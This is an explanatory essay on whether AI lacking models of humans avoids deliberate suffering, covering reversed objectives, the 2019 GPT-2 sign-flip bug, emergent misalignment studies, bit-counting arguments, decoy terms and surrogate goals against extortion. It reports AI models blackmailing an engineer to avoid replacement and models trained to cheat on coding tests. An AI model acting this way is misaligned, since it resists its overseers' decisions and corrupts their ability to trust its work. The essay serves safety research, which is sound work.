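# Targeted suffering and indifferent harm from AI systems that lack models of humans

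## The claim and the terms it uses

Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI from doing harm, suggest developing advanced AI that knows little about human minds. Such a system might still fail and kill everybody, but they argue that it could not deliberately inflict what people would find worse than death. Their argument depends on how much an AI system must know to cause each kind of harm. A system that takes a city apart for its steel and concrete kills the people who live there, and needs to know about metallurgy and logistics to do it. Keeping the same people alive in order to hurt them, which most people would call worse, also requires knowing what keeps humans alive and what they find unbearable.

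Both systems in the example are misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses that word for an AI system with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society at large intend. Its example is an early version of a leading chatbot that sent a user a message saying it could blackmail, threaten, hack and expose them, which nobody had intended. The word also covers far graver behavior. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) lists both killing humans as material and inflicting suffering to make them comply under the single heading of uncontrolled misaligned AI, but the proposal depends on distinguishing the two.

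An AI system's objective is the quantity it acts to increase, such as a chess program's chance of winning. An objective that scores complete ways the world might turn out is usually called a utility function. Trouble can come from what an objective leaves out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) points out that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" to all the others, so an AI might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task. In the paper's example, an AI knocks over a vase of water in its path. The broken vase is a side effect, a change an AI makes to the world that its task did not call for. Nobody can list in advance every side effect to forbid, so some researchers work on impact measures, which are general penalties for changing the world more than a task requires.

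Indifferent harm is death or suffering that results from pursuing a goal in which the victims' welfare plays no part. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* quotes a well-known line by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which says that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." Targeted suffering is suffering that an agent causes because it wants the victims to suffer, either as an end or as a means, such as a threat. A rough test is whether the agent would still have a reason to act if everyone knew that the victims felt nothing. A system that harms people in order to get steel would carry on as before, while a torturer or an extortionist would have no reason to continue.

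### Human models

Much work on making AI safe relies on systems that learn what people want from what people say, do or approve of. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI, called what these systems learn "human models". The term covers models based on expressions of human values, such as stated preferences or observed behaviour, and models of the processes that generate those expressions. It also covers attempts to model or imitate other parts of human thought and behaviour. One of their examples is a model that predicts very accurately whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. They note that this models approval, which is only a proxy for what people would want on reflection, since people judge with limited time and information.

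A human model is information inside an AI system that lets it predict what people think, want, feel or do. Having one is different from having an objective that concerns people. A con artist has an excellent model of the victim but no interest in the victim's welfare, and the same might be true of an AI system. A human-ignorant AI is a capable AI system with few or no human models.

"Few or no" is deliberate, because ignorance of this kind comes in degrees. Kumar and Garrabrant consider an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. People will ride the trains, so it is hard even to state the task without conveying something about people. They add that abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. Training matters too. An AI that learns in a virtual environment generated by a program seems to them much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from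 human text and video, which developers use to train chatbots. Systems can also have different kinds of information about people, a difference that the word "ignorant" doesn't capture. A transit planner might predict how many passengers will board at eight in the morning and have no idea what would frighten them. The second kind of knowledge presumably matters more for the question of deliberate suffering.

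### Extinction, and outcomes worse than extinction

A worse-than-extinction outcome is one worse than the quick death of everyone. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) calls this a hyperexistential catastrophe and defines it as any outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal in this literature.

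Another term, s-risk, is defined by scale instead, as a risk of suffering in astronomical amounts. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, specify that the suffering must be severe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today, possibly in trillions of beings, and contrasts this with extinction, which ends experience altogether. Farmers killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, according to DiGiovanni in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, yet Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, denies that animal farming qualifies, because an s-risk would have to exceed all current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Torturing the people of one city would therefore be targeted suffering but not an s-risk. Most people would consider keeping everyone now alive in torment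 worse than extinction, but even that might fall short of Baumann's threshold.

Tobias Baumann, a researcher who works on reducing s-risks, sorts them by how they come about. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal happens to produce a great deal of suffering. Factory farming is a small-scale example. A future case might be an AI that runs vast numbers of simulations to learn human psychology, if the simulated people can suffer. (Mistreating sentient beings inside a computation is called mind crime.) Agential s-risks arise when an agent wants to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. Baumann also includes here the threats that warring parties might make, and carry out, to force each other to yield. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. An example would be animals on many planets living with hunger, disease and predation, as wild animals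 on Earth do. Baumann offers these scenarios as informed guesses, chosen for illustration, and warns that scenarios nobody has thought of may matter more.

Targeted suffering corresponds fairly well to Baumann's agential class of s-risks, and indifferent harm to his incidental class, but neither match is exact. Baumann's classes include only suffering on an astronomical scale, so the most common picture of indifferent harm, in which an AI quickly kills everyone for their atoms, is not an s-risk. The incidental class is also broader than indifference because it includes agents who would prefer to avoid the suffering but won't make the sacrifices needed to avoid it, as with many people who buy cheap meat. An AI that lacks a model of humans would have no preference about the suffering either way, so it would belong at the indifferent end of the class.

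DiGiovanni observes that an AI could cause an s-risk without wanting to, if creating suffering were instrumental to its goals. But "instrumental" covers both an extortionist, whose threat works only because the victims would suffer, and a simulator of human psychology, who would learn just as much from simulated people who behaved the same way and felt nothing. By the test above, only the extortionist's victims are targets. Baumann likewise classes threats as agential and information-gathering as incidental.

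A near miss falls between targeted suffering and indifferent harm. In a near miss, an AI has goals that come close to human values but are wrong in a way that causes great suffering. For example, an AI that valued keeping people alive but didn't care what their lives were like might preserve them in misery. The suffering would not be targeted, because the AI would not be seeking it, but the AI would not be using people as raw material either. Those who favour human-ignorant AI can reply that a near miss also takes a good deal of information about people, since the AI has to get most of human values right.

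### Where the claim comes from

The idea that some AI failures are much worse than others, and that designers should plan for this, is older than the suggestion about ignorance. In *Suffering-Focused AI Safety*, Gloor (2016) noted that futures in which an uncontrolled AI destroys humanity could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. Gloor recommended "fail-safe" measures because avoiding the worst futures might be much easier than getting everything right.

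Yudkowsky's page, last edited in December 2017, connected the worst futures to the information an AI contains. It treated all possible AI designs as points in a space, where two designs lie close together if a small change, such as a single error, would turn one into the other. Yudkowsky argued that any AI powerful enough to be of real use unavoidably lies close to one that destroys the world, and that the best engineers can do is prevent the errors that lead there. An error is much less likely to lead to a fate worse than death, because most simple utility functions imply only that people die, and an AI has to pick out very particular outcomes to do worse. It is therefore reasonable to stay well away from designs that could pick them out. An AI that held a perfect statement of human values would be too close to such a design, since reversing one sign would make it work against those values.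 Yudkowsky proposed that early AI systems, built for limited tasks, should never contain a full representation of human values, and above all should lack the parts that identify what people dislike more than death, because a system without them "doesn't contain the information needed" to compute those outcomes.

Baumann made a similar suggestion about testing. Developers have to test an advanced AI somewhere, and it might escape. In *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, Baumann proposed setting up the test environment so that an unsafe AI would not model other minds, because modelling minds can lead to both mind crime and extortion. Baumann added the caveat "assuming that's even possible" and expected that many of the essay's suggestions, if not all, might prove infeasible.

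In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant broadened the proposal to human models in general. They worried first that an AI that models its human judges will produce work that looks good to them whether or not it is good. They also argued that, whatever the risk that mistakes in building an AI lead to catastrophe, outcomes worse than extinction seemed more likely if the AI learned human models, because "these worst outcomes depend on the information in human models." They did not regard their arguments as decisive, and asked mainly for more research on AI that does without such models.

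Yudkowsky, Baumann, and Kumar and Garrabrant recommend keeping AI systems ignorant of different things. Yudkowsky would withhold a description of the worst fates, but allows that an AI might learn from examples labelled by people, provided they gave death and everything worse than death the same label. Baumann would withhold knowledge of other minds, including those of other AI systems, but only during testing. Kumar and Garrabrant would withhold knowledge of people as far as possible. Evidence that one kind of ignorance works may not apply to another.

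An early disagreement appears in the comments under Baumann's *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*. Gloor wrote that the worst failures would not arise if nobody tried to align AI with human values, and cited Yudkowsky's page. Baumann was "not so sure", because a completely misaligned AI might still create incidental s-risks or come into conflict with other AI systems.

### The argument in five premises

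None of these authors set the argument out step by step. To get from the contrast between the two cities to a reason for building human-ignorant AI, one needs something like this:

1. Targeted suffering requires information about its victims.
2. A human-ignorant AI lacks that information and will go on lacking it.
3. Its failures are therefore indifferent.
4. Indifferent failures are much less bad than targeted ones.
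5. Ignorance does not raise the chance of failure by so much that it cancels the gain.

Each premise can be tested separately, using different kinds of evidence. A design that caused suffering on purpose with almost no model of humans would count against the premise that doing so requires information about them. To test whether an AI stays ignorant of people, a researcher could examine what it can predict about them when its training ends and again after it has been deployed for some time. The step to indifferent failures also assumes that nobody else supplies what the AI lacks. A person with a grudge knows a lot about people and might give the AI instructions.

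The comparison of badness is partly moral and partly factual. The moral part is the severity ratio, *k*, which is how many times worse a targeted-suffering catastrophe is than plain extinction. People who care most about preventing suffering will set *k* very high. The factual part is whether indifferent failures amount to plain extinction. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares "mostly expect" that an AI far more capable than people would simply kill them, according to *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page accompanying their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But they do not rule out that it would keep records of people and occasionally run emulations of them.

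The last premise concerns expected disvalue, which is the sum of each possible outcome's badness multiplied by its probability. If *k* is 100, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a targeted-suffering catastrophe has the same expected disvalue as a one-in-ten chance of extinction, so a designer who removed the first risk by adding the second would not reduce the total expected disvalue.

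## Reversed objectives and the information needed to cause suffering on purpose

According to the first premise, an AI cannot cause suffering on purpose unless it has information about its victims. The easiest test case is an accident that makes an AI pursue the exact opposite of its objective. The accident doesn't change the AI's knowledge or skill, so the damage depends largely on what its designers had already put into it.

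### V and −V

Yudkowsky uses the letter V for a utility function that captures human values exactly. Suppose engineers write V into an AI, which predicts the outcome of each plan, scores the outcomes on V, and carries out the plan with the highest score. Now suppose an error puts a minus sign in front of V. The AI predicts and plans just as well, but it carries out the plan with the lowest score on V. Because V captures human values exactly, that plan leads to the outcome people would find worst. Yudkowsky compares this to how a calculator that adds 17 and 17 and gets 34 is very close in design to one that gets −34.

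In a human-ignorant AI the same error leads somewhere else. An AI built to produce steel would try, after a reversal, to leave as little steel in the world as possible. It might destroy bridges and hospitals and kill a great many people, but it would have no reason to keep anyone alive in pain. The example in *Thoughts on Human Models* is milder still: an AI that solves puzzles, with its sign reversed, has an objective that concerns only puzzles. This contrast is behind Yudkowsky's advice to stay well away from designs that could pick out the worst outcomes, a principle called hyperexistential separation. (An AI that holds V also invites extortion, because V identifies the most effective threat against it.)

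Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering on the website Reducing Suffering, calls the reversal SignFlip. In Tomasik's scenario, people give an AI a perfect representation of their values and tell it to maximise them. Then a cosmic ray, a particle from space that can change a value in a computer's memory, flips the sign of that objective. The AI spreads to every galaxy within its reach and fills them with torment. The more precisely people had specified their values, the worse the result. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays. Tomasik worries slightly more about human error, although separate teams could each write the utility function and compare results.

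People make errors of this kind. In 2016 John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fraudulent email that looked like a security warning from Google. An aide asked the campaign's technical staff about it, and one of them, Charles Delavan, replied that the email was "legitimate" when he had meant to type "illegitimate". The hackers got into the account. The damage came from a reply that was correct except for that word. Tomasik points out that a reply of pure gibberish would have done no harm.

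SignFlip differs from most near misses because the AI puts all its ability into making things worse. Tomasik contrasts it with an AI that tries to fill the universe with happy creatures but creates ones with severe mental illness because its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. That suffering is a by-product, and Tomasik expects it to be far less dense than the suffering in SignFlip.

### The reversed reward of 2019

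Developers train many AI systems with a reward, a number that measures how good an output was. Even if few systems contain anything like V, let alone a single sign in front of it, a reward does have a sign, and in 2019 a programming error reversed one.

OpenAI was fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a style that people liked. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an already trained model to a particular purpose. Labellers chose the best of four continuations, and the reward was based on their choices. A second term, the KL penalty, kept the text readable by reducing the reward when the model's writing drifted too far from that of the original GPT-2. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that a bug introduced while reorganising the code flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced incoherent text, but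 the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model was optimised for negative ratings while still writing natural English.

The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write only such text, even when continuing an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only once it had finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They suggested that a device like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which workers pull to stop the production line, could have prevented it.

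This was a small accident with a weak model, but it fits the first premise well. The model produced what the labellers' instructions had singled out as bad. If the labellers had rated only grammar, the same bug would presumably have produced bad grammar. Yudkowsky calls the general danger "shalt-not backfire", meaning that telling a system which outcome to avoid makes it easier for an error to produce that outcome.

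Commenters in a forum discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, disagreed widely about how much to worry about such a bug in a far more capable system. One put the chance that a reversed objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed at under one in a million, provided that the AI started out knowing nothing. This commenter argued that such a system would most likely fail to learn, and its developers would switch it off. Another initially estimated roughly one in 3,000, lowered that by about a factor of ten after hearing this argument, and still thought the problem deserved more attention. The first commenter made an exception for an AI that already knew a great deal about the world and was then given a goal, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way.

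The exception has become more relevant than the commenter expected. Developers of language models start with a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing and then apply rewards, though they don't insert a finished goal. GPT-2 was an example. The comforting estimate for a system that starts from nothing therefore doesn't apply to language models.

### Rewarding wrong answers in 2025 and 2026

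The closest recent counterparts to the GPT-2 bug are deliberate. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, on questions about health, law, car maintenance and computer code. An automatic grader rewarded some copies for inaccurate answers and others, for comparison, for accurate ones. The researchers then tested the models on 44 prompts about other matters, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, and counted answers that showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models rewarded for inaccurate answers became misaligned well beyond the subjects of their training, and some mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

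Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It also appears when developers fine-tune a model on examples of bad answers instead of rewarding the model for giving them. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

The experiment with rewards matters more here because a reward is only a number and conveys very little about how to be malicious, while bad examples written by another model might convey a good deal. Wang and colleagues infer that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it. To look for one, they used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that each tend to correspond to a recognisable concept. They found a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned,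 and suppressing it made misaligned versions behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with four models whose weights are public. Adjusting single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models back to nearly normal. Good and bad conduct seem to lie in opposite directions along something these models already represent, as V and −V do.

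Training data that never mentions people can still make a model misaligned. Wang and colleagues produced this effect in GPT-4o with data that included wrong answers in mathematics and science. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that fine-tuning a model on maths problems with invalid solutions made it more inclined to evil. Giving an AI only tasks unrelated to human welfare may therefore not make it safe. If the AI has learned about people from elsewhere, an error in a mathematical task may still turn it against them, so the proposal has to keep knowledge of people out of the whole system, not just out of its objective.

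Partial ignorance may not be enough either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the pretraining data of four models, then fine-tuned each one on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. All four became misaligned, including one pretrained on filtered text. But the paper studies the effects of writing about AI, so its filter is a poor guide to what would happen if a model knew almost nothing about humans. None of these experiments included such a model.

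None of these models comes near to maximising −V. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares them with models that were simply told to be evil. The fine-tuned models' answers became less evil as the questions moved away from the subject of the training, while the models told to be evil showed no such pattern on average. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some misaligned models produce harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned, whereas a true reversal would be more consistent. Wang and colleagues' models also became less coherent as training went on, so the researchers had to pick versions from before the deterioration had gone far. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

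Not every form of cheating has the same effect. In related experiments, researchers train models to cheat on coding tests and check whether they become malicious in other ways. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* contrasts a strong and consistent effect at Anthropic with a less consistent one when Britain's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it on publicly available models. The evidence suggests that a model that knows a lot about people already contains much of what it would need to act against them. A crude error can bring some of this out, but how much a more serious error could bring out is unknown.

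### How many bits would it take?

A rough calculation shows why information matters so much. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes a way to measure how small a target an agent has hit. If the agent would like a share q of all possible outcomes at least as much as the one it got, it has exerted log₂(1/q) bits of optimisation. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking the best of eight outcomes takes three bits.

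Let q be the share of possible outcomes that are worse than extinction, and suppose for illustration that q is one in a million. (Tomasik uses the same number for something different, the fraction of all possible suffering that the future might contain by default.) If an AI arrives at an outcome by a process unrelated to V, the probability that the outcome is worse than extinction is about q. To reach such an outcome reliably, the AI has to distinguish these outcomes from all the others, which takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, of information about V. If q were one in a billion, it would take about 30 bits.

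This supports the case for keeping V out of AI systems. If an AI holds V, one wrong bit is enough to reverse the sign and make the AI cause suffering on purpose. An accident would have to supply about 20 correct bits to do the same to an AI that has no information about V, which would happen by chance about once in a million tries.

It is also bad news, because 20 bits is less than three characters of ordinary text, which take up 24. A smaller leak also raises the danger, but only up to a limit. Suppose an AI receives a message of b bits about V. An AI without the message could guess it at random and be right once in 2ᵇ attempts, so the real message can improve the odds by at most a factor of 2ᵇ. If q is one in a million, one bit raises the maximum probability to two in a million, ten bits to about one in a thousand, and fifteen to about one in thirty. A leak of 20 bits allows near certainty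 if every bit is well chosen.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant similarly argue for low mutual information between an AI's knowledge and human preferences, so that if bugs make the AI's behaviour depend on its knowledge in an unexpected way, that behaviour will depend little on what people care about. Mutual information is the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Fano's inequality, as given in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019), implies that someone trying to identify one of M equally likely possibilities with I bits of mutual information will fail with probability at least 1 − (I + 1)/log₂M. With a million possibilities and one bit, the chance of success is at most about 10%. In *Fano's inequality for random variables*, Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) extended the result to arbitrary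 events, so the target need not be one of M equally likely possibilities.

A 10% ceiling is much weaker protection than a ceiling of two in a million, although both involve one bit. The 10% ceiling is higher because it is based on mutual information, which is an average. A filter that works perfectly 95% of the time and lets all 20 bits through the other 5% leaks one bit on average, yet the AI can find the target one time in twenty. To keep the chance at two in a million, an engineer has to limit the worst leak, not just the average one.

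All these figures depend on q, which nobody knows and which has no value until somebody decides how to count outcomes. The 2008 essay requires a measure over the space of outcomes and says that exact figures can't be calculated for most real problems. If one counts every possible arrangement of matter, almost all arrangements are lifeless, and q is so tiny that finding the worst outcomes might take thousands of bits. But an AI starts on a planet with billions of people, and if one counts only the futures it might plausibly bring about from there, q could be much larger than one in a million. The worst outcomes would then be more likely to happen by chance, and less leaked information would be enough to find them.

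### Is the AI's choice really independent of V?

The reassuring half of the calculation assumes that whatever determines the AI's behaviour is unrelated to V. This assumption clearly fails for a language model. Wang and colleagues found their toxic persona among 2.1 million features, and picking one item out of 2.1 million takes about 21 bits. Fully describing malice to someone who had never come across it would take a book, but once a system has learned the concept, an error only has to select it. Training doesn't pick features at random, so the number of bits needed may well be lower.

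A human-ignorant AI would have no such feature, but knowledge of the physiology of pain might serve as well. For example, an AI that designs anaesthetics might be given a model of the human nervous system but no information about what people think, want or fear. Its objective is to keep activity in the nerves that signal pain as low as possible. If the sign of that objective were reversed, the AI would try to keep that activity as high as possible for as long as possible, which requires living patients, and it could cause agony without knowing that agony exists.

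Under the test used so far, this wouldn't count as targeted suffering, because the AI's objective is only nerve activity and it would act the same way if its victims felt nothing. This result is strange because the victims would suffer as much as if somebody hated them. The classification should therefore give advocates of human-ignorant AI little reassurance.

In 2022, a drug-discovery company tried something similar on a computer. After hearing concerns about the security of such software, it set its machine-learning system to look for harmful molecules instead of harmless ones. Within six hours, the system had generated one of the most potent chemical weapons known and many other molecules predicted to be deadlier. This required information about what poisons people, but none about human psychology. However, the system found ways to kill, which is a lesser danger than causing suffering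 on purpose.

Whether the case of the anaesthetist refutes the first premise depends on what counts as a human model. By the definition used here, a model of the nerves counts because it lets an AI predict some of what people feel, so the premise holds. But to build an AI without human models, designers would then have to withhold much of medicine and pharmacology along with psychology, and probably a good deal of animal biology, because other mammals have similar pain nerves.

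Knowledge of minds in general is a less direct route to this information. An AI that understands other AI systems, or its own workings, knows that agents have goals and that it can thwart them, but that alone won't reveal what human beings find unbearable. It could try to infer people's goals from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined how much such an observer could learn. They divide a person into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. The observer sees only the actions. Someone who moves into the shade on a hot day may want to be cool and be good at achieving that, or may want to be hot and be perfectly bad at it. Every explanation that combines a planner with a reward R has a counterpart with an opposite planner and −R that fits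 every observation equally well. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help much, because turning one into the other takes only a few extra symbols in any reasonable programming language.

Even perfect knowledge of human behaviour doesn't tell an AI whether people want V or −V. Armstrong and Mindermann show that observed behaviour is compatible with any reward, and that some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that people want nothing and just happen to act as they do. To learn what people want, the AI has to add an assumption, for instance that people usually do what is good for them. For a designer who wants an AI to learn human values, a wrong assumption is another way to get the sign wrong, even if no cosmic ray flips a bit and the reward has no bug. The result is more encouraging for a designer who wants an ignorant AI. An AI with no built-in assumptions about human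 rationality might predict people very well and still have no idea what would be worse for them, though a simple assumption would be enough to change that.

### Designs that keep some of the knowledge

An AI that knows nothing about people has limited use, so designers have looked for ways to let it know more without bringing it close to −V. Yudkowsky discusses several of these ways and rejects the most obvious one.

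Designers could guard against a reversed objective by adding a decoy term, W, to the AI's utility function V, so that the AI maximizes U = V + W. Under W, the worst possible event is something pointless, such as the existence of a sheet of paper with a particular long string of characters on it. If a cosmic ray flipped the sign of U, the AI would cover the universe with these sheets of paper, which would be no worse than covering it with paperclips. An extortionist would likewise threaten the AI with producing the paper.

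Yudkowsky objects that an AI able to modify itself would remove W. Nobody would write that string on a sheet of paper by chance, so it would be written only because of the AI's own utility function, either because an error reverses the function or because an enemy exploits it. An AI that wants to prevent this can therefore make it much less likely by deleting W from the next version of itself, without giving up anything it cares about. It would remove W for the same reason the designers added it, which was to guard against errors and threats.

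One possible repair is to choose an event that nobody minds but that would occasionally happen anyway. The AI would then have a reason to keep W, because deleting it would let the penalized event happen. But the decoy attracts a reversed AI only if a tonne of matter devoted to it scores worse on U than the worst suffering the AI could create with the same tonne. A correctly working AI would therefore treat each natural occurrence as extremely bad, and might neglect everything else to prevent it. To keep that effort small, Yudkowsky asks for an event that is very easy to prevent. Even so, V is still present in full, and the decoy would not divert the AI if an error reversed V but left W unchanged.

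Yudkowsky prefers to leave the dangerous part of V out from the start. An AI built for a limited task would avoid all effects on the world except those its operators had approved, so it would avoid terrible effects without needing a description of which effects are terrible. Reversing the sign of its objective would produce an AI that tried to cause as many unapproved changes as it could. That might well kill everyone, but the AI would have no more reason to torture people than to make any other unapproved change. Removing parts of the objective before reversing it would not change this, because none of the parts describes a fate worse than death.

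The list of approved effects contains some information about people, up to one bit per decision. Most of it would concern ordinary matters, such as whether the AI may dig up a road, and would do little to help the AI distinguish death from anything worse. Records of what the operators had refused, and why, would be more dangerous. There is also a practical difficulty, since limits on an AI's impact make most sense for systems that act directly in the real world, and these are likely to need human models anyway, according to *Thoughts on Human Models*.

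The third design gives death and everything worse the same label, "bad", in the examples an AI learns from. Lesser misfortunes would get another label, meaning that the AI should notice them and describe them to its operators. An AI whose objective was reversed would then seek out "bad" outcomes but would have no reason to prefer torment to a quick death. If one in a thousand of the outcomes labeled "bad" were worse than death, and the AI chose among them at random, the risk of such an outcome would be one in a thousand. The risk might be lower in practice, since killing people is usually easier than keeping them alive in misery.

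Yudkowsky warns of "subtleties" that might still let an error lead to the true V, and one may come from how machines learn labels. A system trained on labelled examples generally learns a score for how confident it is that the label applies, rather than a plain yes or no. Atrocities may well get the highest scores because they are the least ambiguous cases. A reversed AI that pursued the highest score would then aim for them, even though no labeller had ever ranked them below death.

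Warnings can also teach a model about what they warn against. *Research note on negated reward hacking* describes fine-tuning a language model on documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, each with a notice that its contents were false. The model learned about the cheats anyway, as did another model trained on the documents without the notices. The project took a few days and included only two training runs for each kind of document, and when the models did cheat, they mostly used a simpler method of their own. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that labeling something as bad keeps a model from learning about it.

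Two readers raised broader objections in the comments under Yudkowsky's page. One found it hard to imagine a way to learn what people value that didn't reveal just as much about what they disvalue, because learning values requires comparisons. Finding out whether someone values being free of pain, for example, means comparing it with being in pain. The single label partly answers this objection because it withholds all comparisons among the outcomes at the bottom of the scale, and comparisons between cheeseburgers and salads can't replace them. But comparisons between mild and bad burns might, since an AI that has learned that people mind bad burns more can extend the pattern to burns that nobody labelled.

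The other objection is that an AI with one label for death and everything worse cannot choose the lesser evil. It would be indifferent between human extinction and a worse outcome, and it would not grant a severely ill person's plea to die. The same reader conceded that how much this matters depends on how often such choices arise. In Yudkowsky's design, the AI performs limited tasks and its operators decide what it may do, so a doctor or patient could still make the choice that the AI cannot. The defect becomes serious if the AI has to act when nobody is there to ask, or if it is powerful enough that its own indifference determines the outcome.

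## Threats, learned cruelty and cruel instructions

A reversed objective could lead an AI to cause suffering by accident. An AI might also cause suffering on purpose, because threats get results, because its training made it cruel, or because somebody ordered it to. Keeping the AI ignorant of people helps only if the AI itself needs to know about them, and in several of these cases a human already has that knowledge.

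### Threats made by an AI

Extortion means threatening to do something harmful that one would otherwise have no interest in doing. An extortionist has to know what the victim wants to avoid and predict whether the victim will believe the threat and give in. A victim who gives in loses money or power. The worst suffering comes when the victim refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, perhaps to keep later threats believable.

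AI systems have already made threats in tests. In 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 in an invented scenario in which an engineer who was having an affair planned to replace it. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic then tested 16 models. According to its findings, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, models from every developer at least sometimes resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar conduct when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.

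This kind of blackmail requires a model of humans. The AI has to know that people hide affairs and will give up a lot to keep them hidden. A human-ignorant AI could have the same information and not see how to use it. Anthropic's remedy was to teach its models more, rather than to keep them ignorant. According to The Next Web (2026), the company wrote training data in which fictional AI characters in the same situation choose not to blackmail anyone and explain why blackmail is wrong. Every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test. That is a good result, but a test with known scenarios can't show what a far more capable system would do with a threat that nobody had thought of.

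An AI that doesn't understand people can still make cruder threats. Suppose an AI running a power grid gets more computing hardware each time it causes a blackout, because its operators are desperate to restore the supply. It can learn to cause blackouts just from a record of its actions and what followed them. That record is a very thin human model, since the AI can use it to predict what the operators will do, but the AI needn't know that people freeze without power. Blackouts can kill, and an AI that kept experimenting might discover something that worked even better. But it would have to find the worst threats by trial and error, while an AI that understood people could think of them without experimenting.

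A human-ignorant AI could also use another system's knowledge of people. It might compete for resources with an AI that serves people and holds a detailed description of what they value. To extort this rival, it would need to learn only which outcomes the rival ranks lowest. It could then threaten to torture people without understanding why the threat works. So if one developer builds an ignorant AI, people are only partly protected as long as other developers build AI that knows what people fear.

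### Threats aimed at an AI or its owners

*Thoughts on Human Models* points out that an AI with human values gives rivals a reason to threaten people. To coerce an AI that cares only about steel, a rival would have to threaten its steel, and if the AI refused to give in, the result would be ruined steel rather than harm to people.

The AI's indifference, rather than its ignorance, protects people here. An AI that knew everything about human pain but cared only about steel would be just as hard to influence by threatening people. Ignorance might make the indifference more credible, because a rival that examined the AI would find nothing about human welfare to target.

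But someone who wants a million tonnes of steel, or control of the AI itself, can threaten the AI's owners or their families. The AI's ignorance of humans doesn't prevent this, because the person making the threat can work out what the owners fear without the AI's help. A very capable AI may even make the problem worse, because its owners have much more to hand over.

### Surrogate goals

One defence against threats leaves the AI's knowledge of people intact. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent called Alice who wants money but cares even more about survival, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. Alice then adopts what Baumann calls a surrogate goal, one unrelated to her existing goals. She now wants to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across, so Bob can get the same money by threatening to make one. Alice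 may lose as much money as before, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere instead of killing her.

Yudkowsky's decoy term W resembles a surrogate goal. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces surrogate goals to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and notes that Yudkowsky considered something similar independently. Yudkowsky objects that the AI would delete the decoy, but Baumann doesn't think this defeats the idea. The AI could also value keeping its goals as they are, although Baumann admits that it isn't clear how to build that in. Alternatively, an AI that chooses a whole policy in advance, instead of the best act at each moment, would take threats against the sphere seriously because that policy serves its original goals.

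Alice has to choose her surrogate goal carefully. Preventing murder would not work, because a death threat would target both of her goals at once. Bob should be able to make a stronger threat by threatening a bigger sphere, since otherwise he may add a death threat to the small one. Threatening to create the sphere should also be about as profitable for Bob as threatening Alice's life. If it is more profitable, Alice will face more extortion, and if it is less profitable, Bob has a reason to punish her for adopting the goal by targeting something she already cared about.

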